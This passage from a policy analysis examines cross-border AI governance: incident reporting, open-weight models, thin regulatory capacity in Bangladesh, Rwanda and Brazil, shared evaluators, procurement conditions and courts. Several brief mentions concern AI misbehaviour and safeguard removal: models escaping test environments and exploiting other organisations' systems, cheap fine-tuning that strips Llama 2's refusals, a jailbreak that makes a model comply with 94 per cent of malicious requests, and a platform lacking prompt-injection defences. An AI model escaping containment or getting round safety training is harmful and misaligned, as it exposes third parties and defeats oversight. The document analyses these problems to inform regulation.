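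California's law lets officials pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but it does not mention foreign governments. The EU shares reports with national authorities in its member states. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which would connect the two largest home states. No host state in Africa or South Asia has a comparable arrangement.

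The medicines system warns countries about harm much better than AI governance does. When WHO confirmed what was in the syrups that killed Gambian children, it issued an alert that every national regulator could read. AI has incident databases compiled from news reports, but no body that receives confidential reports from companies and must warn the countries affected.

AI models that escape testing could realistically harm organisations in other countries. California's November announcement referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in other organisations' systems. A Kenyan hospital that found an intruder in its network would have to report it to Kenyan officials, who might have no way to learn that a test in California had caused it.

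These rules do not cover many of the harms that host states see most often. For example, a chatbot that writes thousands of convincing scam messages in Hausa does not cause a critical safety incident under California's definition, no matter how many people lose their savings.

### Holding back a model

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a pause in the general release of Anthropic's new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. No law required the pause. An unreleased model can't help criminals in any country, so the pause protects a bank in Accra as much as a bank in San Francisco, at no cost to Ghana. But Anthropic can end the pause whenever it wants, and Ghana has no say in that decision.

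A partial release protects people unevenly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of its Mythos model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers had similar tools. The named partners were mostly large American companies. When they repair a popular browser or operating system, users everywhere benefit. But a tax office that runs software written by a local contractor gets no help with that software unless someone gives it access to the model too.

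The European Commission has the strongest existing power to act against a company that breaks its safety commitments. It can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but only in the EU. California would gain the power to shut down a model if legislators adopt the November recommendations. If the model ran on computers in California, a shutdown would in practice reach users everywhere. The state would act to protect Californians, so any benefit to other countries would be incidental. Those countries could also lose, without warning, a service their hospitals depend on.

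Courts are another possible substitute. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that new lawsuits, still in their early stages, have been filed against AI companies over the risk of losing control of their models. The Kenyan judgment against Worldcoin suggests that a determined group can make a court act where a regulator has not. But a Kenyan group suing a company in California would have to pay for American lawyers and show that an American court should hear the case.

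Host states have one useful power of their own, which is to block a service. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access to Grok, xAI's chatbot, after people used it to create sexual images of real women without their consent. They did not need to test the model, because the harm was visible. xAI restricted the feature within days, and both countries restored access within about three weeks. Regulators in Britain and Europe were pressing the company at the same time, so the blocks alone don't explain the restriction.

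As a concession, the company said it would block some kinds of image where they were illegal. A user's protection then depended on whether their country had a law against such images and whether the company expected anyone to enforce it. When a company applies safeguards country by country, those it adopts for strict states do not extend to lenient ones.

### Models that anyone can download

The Seoul commitments sensibly refer to securing *unreleased* model weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model. The developer can't see how people use it, correct a fault in copies they already have, or withdraw it. Users are in the same position as the soybean farmers, except that copying is even easier because a file can be duplicated many times overnight.

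Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 and used a single graphics processor to retrain the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 until it refused almost no harmful requests. Developers have since looked for safeguards that survive this kind of retraining, with modest success. Some open models also start with weak protection. The American government's testing centre reported in September 2025 that a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards. The American models it tested complied with 8 per cent. The centre was judging a rival country's product and had an official interest in the outcome, but the gap is large.

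No one can hold a developer to its safety commitments after it publishes a model's weights. The developer's home state may influence the decision to publish, but a host state can't, because it can block only an app or website. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, but the model's weights stayed available for download.

Open weights also help countries with thin regulatory capacity. Nolan quotes Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, arguing that every organisation needs control of "the turn-on and turn-off button" for the AI it uses. A government that runs its own copy keeps it even if a foreign company or ministry changes its mind. Downloadable models are also the easiest to test. Kenya and Singapore could examine the two models in the 2025 language exercise without asking the developers for special access. These advantages are considerable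 for models that are safe enough to release, but they don't outweigh the inability to recall a model that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon.

### Moving to lighter rules

Shipowners register under flags of convenience, and AI developers could in principle choose where to put their headquarters, computers or launches in a similar way, though the evidence differs for each.

Under the Seoul definition, a signatory that moved its headquarters to another country would immediately change its home government. Manus, an AI agent company that began in China, moved its base to Singapore in 2025. It was not a signatory, and it seems to have moved more for foreign investment and technology than for looser safety rules.

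Firms have moved computing to avoid a rule. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on rented servers containing American chips that export rules kept out of China. There is no comparable case of a company moving its training to escape a safety rule, perhaps because hardly any such rules existed until recently. Companies will be more tempted to do so as Europe and California tighten their rules.

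India shows how hard it is to infer companies' motives from their investments. Around the New Delhi summit, Google reaffirmed plans for a $15 billion AI centre in Visakhapatnam, and OpenAI became the first customer of a new Indian data-centre business. The Asia Group also reports that India and the United States pledged regulation that puts growth ahead of restriction. But electricity, land and a market of more than a billion people would have attracted these companies anyway. Officials in a country that hosts data centres can also visit them and control their power supply, which could give the country leverage if the officials knew what to ask for.

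Companies already decide where to launch products partly based on local rules. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, while offering them elsewhere. People in countries with fewer rules got the product first, including any faults it had. If every country had equally light rules, the company would have no stricter market to prepare a safer version for, so nobody would get one.

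### Whether control in the home state is enough

Some would reply that little of this matters for the worst risks, because severe harm begins where companies build and store the models. On this view, if the United States and China make their developers test models for biological weapons risks, secure the weights and withhold dangerous models, everyone is safer and a regulator in Dhaka or Lima adds nothing. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) partly supports this view. It separates risks that domestic regulation and cooperation from companies can address, such as disinformation and surveillance, from cross-border risks that no national parliament can manage alone, such as misaligned systems and concentrated power.

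The argument is persuasive for risks that arise before release. Only someone with access to a company's systems can prevent the theft of a model's weights or stop the model from escaping during training. A pandemic caused with a model's help would also reach the home state, so its government would have a strong interest in preventing one. Host states with few scientists would waste their time by repeating the tests for weapons risks that the British institute already runs. If they are given the institute's findings, they would do better to rely on those, as small medicines regulators rely on larger ones.

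The home state is best placed to control these risks, but it still has to act. American federal law does not yet require the testing that Amodei and others want, and at New Delhi Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised global oversight of AI. Safeguards are also expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring for its Astra model requires about 20 per cent more computing, according to Constantin, so companies have a reason to cut back on safeguards where nobody checks.

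Relying on regulators in a company's home country fails when the harm stays inside the host country. Iluobe and Selvan note that OpenAI documented attempts in 2025 to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election. The company could spot them in its own records, but American law gave it little reason to look, and Ghana's election officials could not search those records themselves. The same applies to scams in local languages and medical advice that ignores local diseases, since American regulators have little reason to check how a chatbot behaves in a language like Wolof.

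Relying on the developer's home government for supervision also fails where that government is itself the concern. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe how poorer countries come to depend on models, computing and rules that others design. A government that worries about foreign surveillance, or about losing access in a trade dispute, is not reassured by the home government's supervision. Lesotho licensed Starlink while negotiating over American tariffs, and a small country might find it just as hard to refuse an American AI service.

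Cyberattacks fall between these cases. Strict control in the home state makes criminals less likely to get a powerful hacking model, but it can't prevent every leak, and open models will probably reach the same level later. An attack then hits a power company or ministry in another country, often one with old software and few security staff. By then, good testing in California no longer helps. The victim's government needs people who can restore the systems, and needs to know quickly which model the attackers used and which flaw they exploited. The developer may have that information, but neither California's law nor the EU's clearly requires anyone to share it.

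## AI oversight in states with thin capacity

Some of the work of governing AI has to happen in the country where people use it. Only local officials can check how a hospital in Dhaka uses a diagnostic tool, or help a ministry recover from an attack that an AI model made easier. Most governments have published some kind of AI policy, but far fewer have officials who could apply it.

### What the AI governance indices count

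*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) scored 135 countries from 0 to 100 on how they govern AI. Researchers in each country recorded the laws, policies and projects they could verify between November 2023 and September 2025. Government policy on 17 topics, from children's rights to public purchasing, makes up 60 per cent of the score, general conditions such as the rule of law 30 per cent, and the work of civil society groups 10 per cent. A country loses points if there is credible evidence that its government uses AI in ways that gravely threaten rights, such as mass surveillance. The average score was about 35, with 55 for the Global North and 27 for the Global South.

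In the first edition, in 2024, the average Global South country had a policy on 2.5 of the topics. It now has one on 4.7, a rise of 83 per cent. The average for rich countries rose from 8.2 to 11.1. Adams and colleagues also counted 76 cases in which a country gained binding rules on a topic, and only nine were in the Global South.

Comparing the gains of rich countries with those of the Global South is slightly unfair, because the index credits European law to each of 21 EU members separately, which accounts for 51 of the 76 gains. Excluding those members, the 16 or so other rich countries in the index made 16 gains, while the 98 countries of the Global South made nine.

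A written policy is also weak evidence that a country is carrying it out. In the Global South, researchers found evidence of implementation for only 45 per cent of the topics that policies addressed. Worldwide, 70 countries had run training courses or workshops to implement their policies, but only 28 had an independent oversight body. The researchers relied on public evidence, so they may have missed unpublicised work inside ministries.

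The AGILE Index, another attempt to measure AI governance, covers only 40 countries, so it is of little use for comparing the poorest ones. Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, cite its 2025 edition, which placed middle-income countries more than 40 percentage points behind high-income ones in putting regulation into practice. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count two Global South members in the network of AI safety institutes, Singapore and Kenya. Singapore is richer per person than most of Europe, so only Kenya could be short of money in the way most host states are.

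Writers disagree about why so few of these policies are binding. Vilas Dhar, who runs an American foundation and wrote a foreword to the Global Index, blames weak bargaining power against the countries and companies that own the technology. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who audit AI systems, think skills would develop if somebody required evaluations and paid for them. Chowdhury and Das, both former Bangladeshi civil servants, stress the lack of institutions.

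Peru's record suggests that bargaining power alone does not determine whether a country can regulate foreign technology. In September 2025, Peru issued a binding decree that bans manipulative and deceptive uses of AI and protects children. A middle-income country can therefore write binding rules for foreign technology, but Peru has yet to show that it can enforce them against a large company.

### Drafts, bills and offices that have not opened

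Bangladesh's draft AI policy for 2026–2030 sorts systems into four risk classes, much as the EU does. It would ban social scoring and real-time biometric surveillance in public places, and require an impact assessment for high-risk uses such as health care, policing and credit. Chowdhury and Das count seven proposed regulatory bodies. Wasif (2026), in *Bangladesh’s AI Moment*, points out that the lead agency was not yet operating and that the independent oversight committee needed an Act of Parliament that nobody had drafted. The Daily Star's *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services* describes a fund of 200 to 250 crore taka (roughly US$16 million to US$20 million) through 2030, but it is for research, development and commercialisation rather than oversight.

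Bangladesh elected a new government in February 2026. BSS's *Bangladesh formulating human-centric national AI Policy* (2026) reports that in July the technology minister said the government was still formulating its national AI policy. The seven bodies may therefore never appear in that form. An earlier strategy, from 2019–20, also had detailed plans, but Wasif says almost none of them materialised.

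Rwanda approved its AI policy in April 2023, at an estimated cost of US$76.5 million over five years. In 2023 the government had raised US$1.2 million, less than 2 per cent of the total. That figure is old, but Chowdhury and Das report that the promised Responsible AI Office had still not opened in April 2026. Rwanda's medicines regulator is at WHO maturity level 3, so the government can build a working agency when it has the money and the time.

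Brazil has more capacity, but its AI bill has stalled for political reasons. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in December 2024. The lower house planned a vote for 27 May 2026 and missed it, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). In June the president of the house made any vote conditional on an agreement with the Senate, as Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026) reports. Only the executive may propose new administrative structures, according to Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil’s AI Act*, so the government also had to send a second bill to create the system that would enforce the first. The main bill, which would also make AI developers pay copyright holders, was still in the lower house on 5 November, according to Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's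 AI Bill and News Copyright*.

India has chosen not to pass a general AI law for now. Guidelines its electronics ministry issued in November 2025 rely on existing statutes and sector regulators, with a group of ministries to coordinate them and a safety institute to advise. Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risk, which Iluobe and Selvan found unusual among African strategies. A digital economy bill before Nigeria's National Assembly in early 2026 proposed annual impact assessments for high-risk systems.

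### What twelve officials could do

Chowdhury and Das expect Bangladesh's new data authority to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the government's technology division, most of whom have no background in machine learning. The EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works, keep logs, and allow for human oversight. Under a similar law, Bangladesh's officials would have to check this documentation, test systems already in use, investigate serious incidents, answer complaints, vet the private firms that certify some products, and defend their decisions in court.

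Suppose the rules covered 300 high-risk systems in the first year, across banks, hospitals, police and ministries. South African assessors take about 85 hours to review a generic medicine in full. An AI assessment would probably take longer, because the reviewer has no approved original to compare the system with, but 85 hours is a reasonable minimum. The other figures below are guesses, which readers can replace with their own.

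| Task | Cases a year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review impact assessments | 300 | 85 | 25,500 |
| Inspect and test systems in use | 30 | 200 | 6,000 |
| Investigate serious incidents | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Answer complaints | 500 | 6 | 3,000 |
| Write guidance, vet private certifiers, go to court | – | – | 4,000 |
| Total | | | 40,500 |

If two of the twelve staff run the office and the other ten each have 1,600 working hours a year for these tasks, the authority has 16,000 hours but would need 40,000.

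The European system requires fewer official reviews than this, since most makers of high-risk systems check their own compliance and officials read the file only if they have a reason to. But the other four tasks would still take 15,000 hours, and the remaining 1,000 would be enough to review about 12 of the 300 assessments. If each official needs six months to learn the job and returns to their previous ministry after two years, the authority loses a quarter of its hours to training, leaving too few even for the other four tasks.

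The full workload needs only about 25 caseworkers, few for a country of more than 170 million people. Malawi's medicines regulator has had twice as many staff. It would be harder to recruit and keep 25 people who can test an AI system, since a bank can pay them more. Chowdhury and Das recommend one well-funded regulator that starts with two or three sectors. Starting with credit alone would reduce the figures in every row of the table except perhaps the last.

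Even rich governments are finding AI oversight difficult. Only eight of the EU's 27 members had named their national enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline, and the EU has since postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Relying on foreign test results

Relying on reviews by foreign regulators could cut the time spent reading assessments, which is the largest row of the table. A South African assessor spends about 25 hours on a generic medicine that a trusted regulator has already reviewed. If 200 of the 300 AI systems came with a foreign review of similar quality, reading the assessments would take 13,500 hours and the total would fall to 28,500. That is still nearly twice the hours the twelve officials can work.

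A regulator can rely on a foreign review only if a trustworthy one exists. When developers check their own systems, the regulator has only the developer's opinion to go on. The British and American institutes can offer something better, but only for the models that developers let them test. The closest example of such reliance for AI is probably the institutes' joint testing in several languages, in which Kenya took part, but no regulator had to make a decision based on the results.

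The foreign review must also cover the system in use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an audit of a Latin American government's model that scored 3.9 million children for risk. The model's developers had left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the training and testing data, but the system scored them anyway. A foreign regulator could have approved the software without noticing, because the mistake was in how the government applied it. The same paper cites three audits in India, which all found that commercial face and speech recognition services that did well on Western tests did much worse with Indian users.

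Countries with thin capacity can rely on assessments made abroad for dangers that are the same everywhere, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Local officials would still have to check whether a system suits the people it is used on.

Critics of the comparison with medicines argue that AI changes much faster. East Africa's joint medicine reviews took a median of 259 days in 2023, and a developer may replace a chatbot's model in less time than that. Medicines regulators partly address this problem by requiring fresh approval when a company changes a recipe or factory. An AI regulator could similarly ask for new tests when a supplier changes the model, the training data or the purpose. This would be practical for a hospital tool with a local supplier, but much less so for a chatbot that a foreign company updates without telling anyone. The speed of change matters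 less for many government systems, which may run for years after a ministry buys them.

### A shared regional evaluator

Pooling worked for generic medicines partly because ten countries wanted to license the same tablet. Welfare ministries seldom buy the same scoring system, so countries would have less work to share through a regional AI evaluator. It would be better to start with the chatbots and translation tools that people use across borders. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could write one set of test questions in Kiswahili and train one group of people to judge the answers, and Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal could do the same in Bengali.

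Each country would first need a few people able to take part, as ZaZiBoNa's members did. The evaluator would need a steady income and a host country whose courts could not freeze its bank account over a contract dispute, as happened to AFRINIC in Mauritius.

Nobody seems to have built such a body for AI, but some evidence suggests the work is feasible. Between 2022 and 2026, Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, assessed 13 AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific for the German development agency GIZ, and the two organisations published the method for others to use. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee yields from photographs, they recommended a better balance of men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before any release. A platform giving farming advice in Kenya and India had no organised defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides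 instructions in text to make a model misbehave. Eticas has an interest in describing this work as cheap and useful because it does such work itself, but a small team did find faults that the developers could fix.

The projects that followed this advice received no certificate, contract or other reward. A regional evaluator would have the same weakness if its findings were only advisory, and national governments could be as slow to act on them as ZaZiBoNa's members have been.

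Diplomatic cooperation is moving faster than shared testing. Bangladesh decided in August 2026 to join the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an observer, according to BSS's *Bangladesh joins global AI body as WAICO observer* (2026). Observer status may help in negotiations, but it does not give the country people who can test AI systems.

### Conditions on public money

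WHO's prequalification of medicines gets its force from donors' purchasing rules. AI has no comparable evaluator and no donors with such rules, which is a serious objection to copying the medicines system. However, Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the US$350 million to US$600 million a year set aside for AI in development. They know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding.

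When a government buys an AI system, it can use the contract to require the supplier to let an independent tester examine the system, to publish the results and to wait for final payment until the system passes. This needs no new agency or statute, and Jamaica's telephone licence showed that a contract can bind both sides more firmly than a law. But the government needs a purchasing official who understands the test and can refuse a supplier with political connections.

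Chile has made some progress in overseeing AI through public purchasing. A December 2023 directive from its public purchasing agency covers how to evaluate AI suppliers, manage contracts, reduce bias and audit algorithms. Brazil has a similar mandate and an online platform to help agencies buy AI. Only 15 of the 135 countries in the Global Index have both a policy on buying AI and a government project to carry it out.

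The audit of the child-risk model shows how purchasing conditions can fail. The developers reported a score of 0.94 on a measure where 1 means the model ranks every child correctly. The auditors found that at the government's alert threshold, the model missed about one in four children whom the authorities later separated from their families. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. The contract should therefore include a publication requirement from the start, before anyone knows what the audit will find.

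Purchasing rules also offer weak protection when the government itself causes the harm. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that governments were using AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks in 35 of the 135 countries, including some rich democracies.

Purchasing rules might not apply when a ministry accepts AI for free. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a US$200 million partnership offering grants, free use of Anthropic's models and technical help for health and education in poorer countries. Governments also do not buy most of the chatbots that people use on their phones, so these fall outside the system, just as ordinary cough syrups fell outside prequalification.

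### A few rules that need little judgement

A small regulator can enforce a rule most easily when it can see a breach without testing anything. Britain's fourteen-day limit on embryo research is such a rule, as was the fixed return in Jamaica's licence.

A resolution by Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine that took effect in August 2026 forbids AI systems from telling patients a diagnosis, prognosis or treatment decision directly. A patient who receives one from a hospital's chatbot has evidence of the violation on the screen. But the council regulates doctors, so it probably can't do much about a foreign chatbot that someone consults at home.

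Other rules that look fixed need a lot of judgement. Peru's ban on manipulative AI requires someone to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation. Bangladesh's proposed ban on real-time biometric surveillance is clearer, but the police are the most likely offenders, and an official on loan from a ministry would be poorly placed to stop them. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law partly avoids these problems because people can ask for a human to reconsider a decision that a computer made alone, without waiting for an inspector to act.

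The simplest rule may measure the wrong thing. New York City requires employers that use AI in hiring to publish a yearly audit comparing overall results for different groups. Fewer than 5 per cent of these employers published one, and a system with acceptable overall results can still fail particular groups at particular stages of hiring. A rule can also be easy to enforce and still do damage. In February 2026 India gave platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order. With so little time, platforms will probably delete content before checking it.

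The pace of AI development matters less for bans on particular uses than for testing, because a ban on social scoring applies to next year's models as well as this year's. But rules about technical details go out of date quickly. To address this, Bangladesh's draft would be reviewed in 2028 and expire in 2030 unless the government renews it, which is a sensible precaution given Jamaica's trouble in getting out of a rigid licence.

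### Using the courts and regulators that already exist

Wasif notes that a World Bank handbook advises countries with limited regulatory capacity to use existing institutions for AI. India's guidelines take the same approach, and Brazil has ended up doing so while its AI bill is pending. Brazil's telecommunications regulator requires operators to follow eight principles for AI, including reliability and non-discrimination, although a company could argue for years about what they mean. The data protection authority is supervising three companies while they test AI products, with help from the University of São Paulo. This teaches officials about AI, but three companies are a very small share of the market.

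Of the five options, this one has the best record for AI itself. Brazil's data authority suspended Meta's AI training on users' posts, and a Kenyan court ordered the deletion of Worldcoin's iris scans. Courts in Argentina have also ruled against a government. Buenos Aires could legally use its facial recognition system only to find people on a list of fugitives. Two civil society organisations sued, and in 2022 court-ordered technical examinations revealed searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. The courts declared the system unconstitutional.

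A judge's power to demand evidence was essential there, and private groups lack it. When Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, the authorities refused it access, so it could publish only its method and its findings on human rights. Courts can do this work for a regulator if the law lets groups sue in the public interest, judges are willing to rule against ministries, and someone can pay the lawyers and technical experts.

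But courts usually act after the harm is done, as the Kenyan court did. An agency that stretches its powers may also lose its case, as Nigeria's advertising regulator did against Facebook's local company. Legislators can reduce that risk by giving an existing authority one specific new power at a time. In June 2026 a committee of Brazil's lower house approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill would require disclosure, human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination. A consumer authority could enforce the first two without a laboratory.

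### Company money in national strategies

A government short of experts may let the companies it intends to regulate help write its plans. Chowdhury and Das, citing the law and policy journal Just Security, report that Google committed US$2.1 million to developing Nigeria's AI strategy. They add that the strategy drew on a Google report recommending a cloud-first policy, which would benefit Google's cloud business. The US$2.1 million is a small sum for Google, but it is more than Rwanda had raised for its own AI policy in 2023.

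The evidence of capture is mixed. Iluobe and Selvan rate Nigeria's strategy as one of only two in their African sample that give high priority to safety, so company money did not stop it from addressing risk. They found that nearly all the strategies and 35 official statements they read lacked sustained attention to dependence on foreign technology and the concentration of power. Those are the subjects a cloud company would have most reason to avoid, but strategies without a known corporate sponsor neglect them too.

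Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh all worked with the public bodies GIZ and UNESCO, which have less commercial interest in the outcome than Google does. But expert advice on designing a regulator does not provide the staff to run one. A government with no money for drafting will probably accept outside help, and refusing all of it could leave the country with no plan. The government could at least publish who paid for the help and bar sponsors from writing the purchasing rules for contracts they will later bid on.
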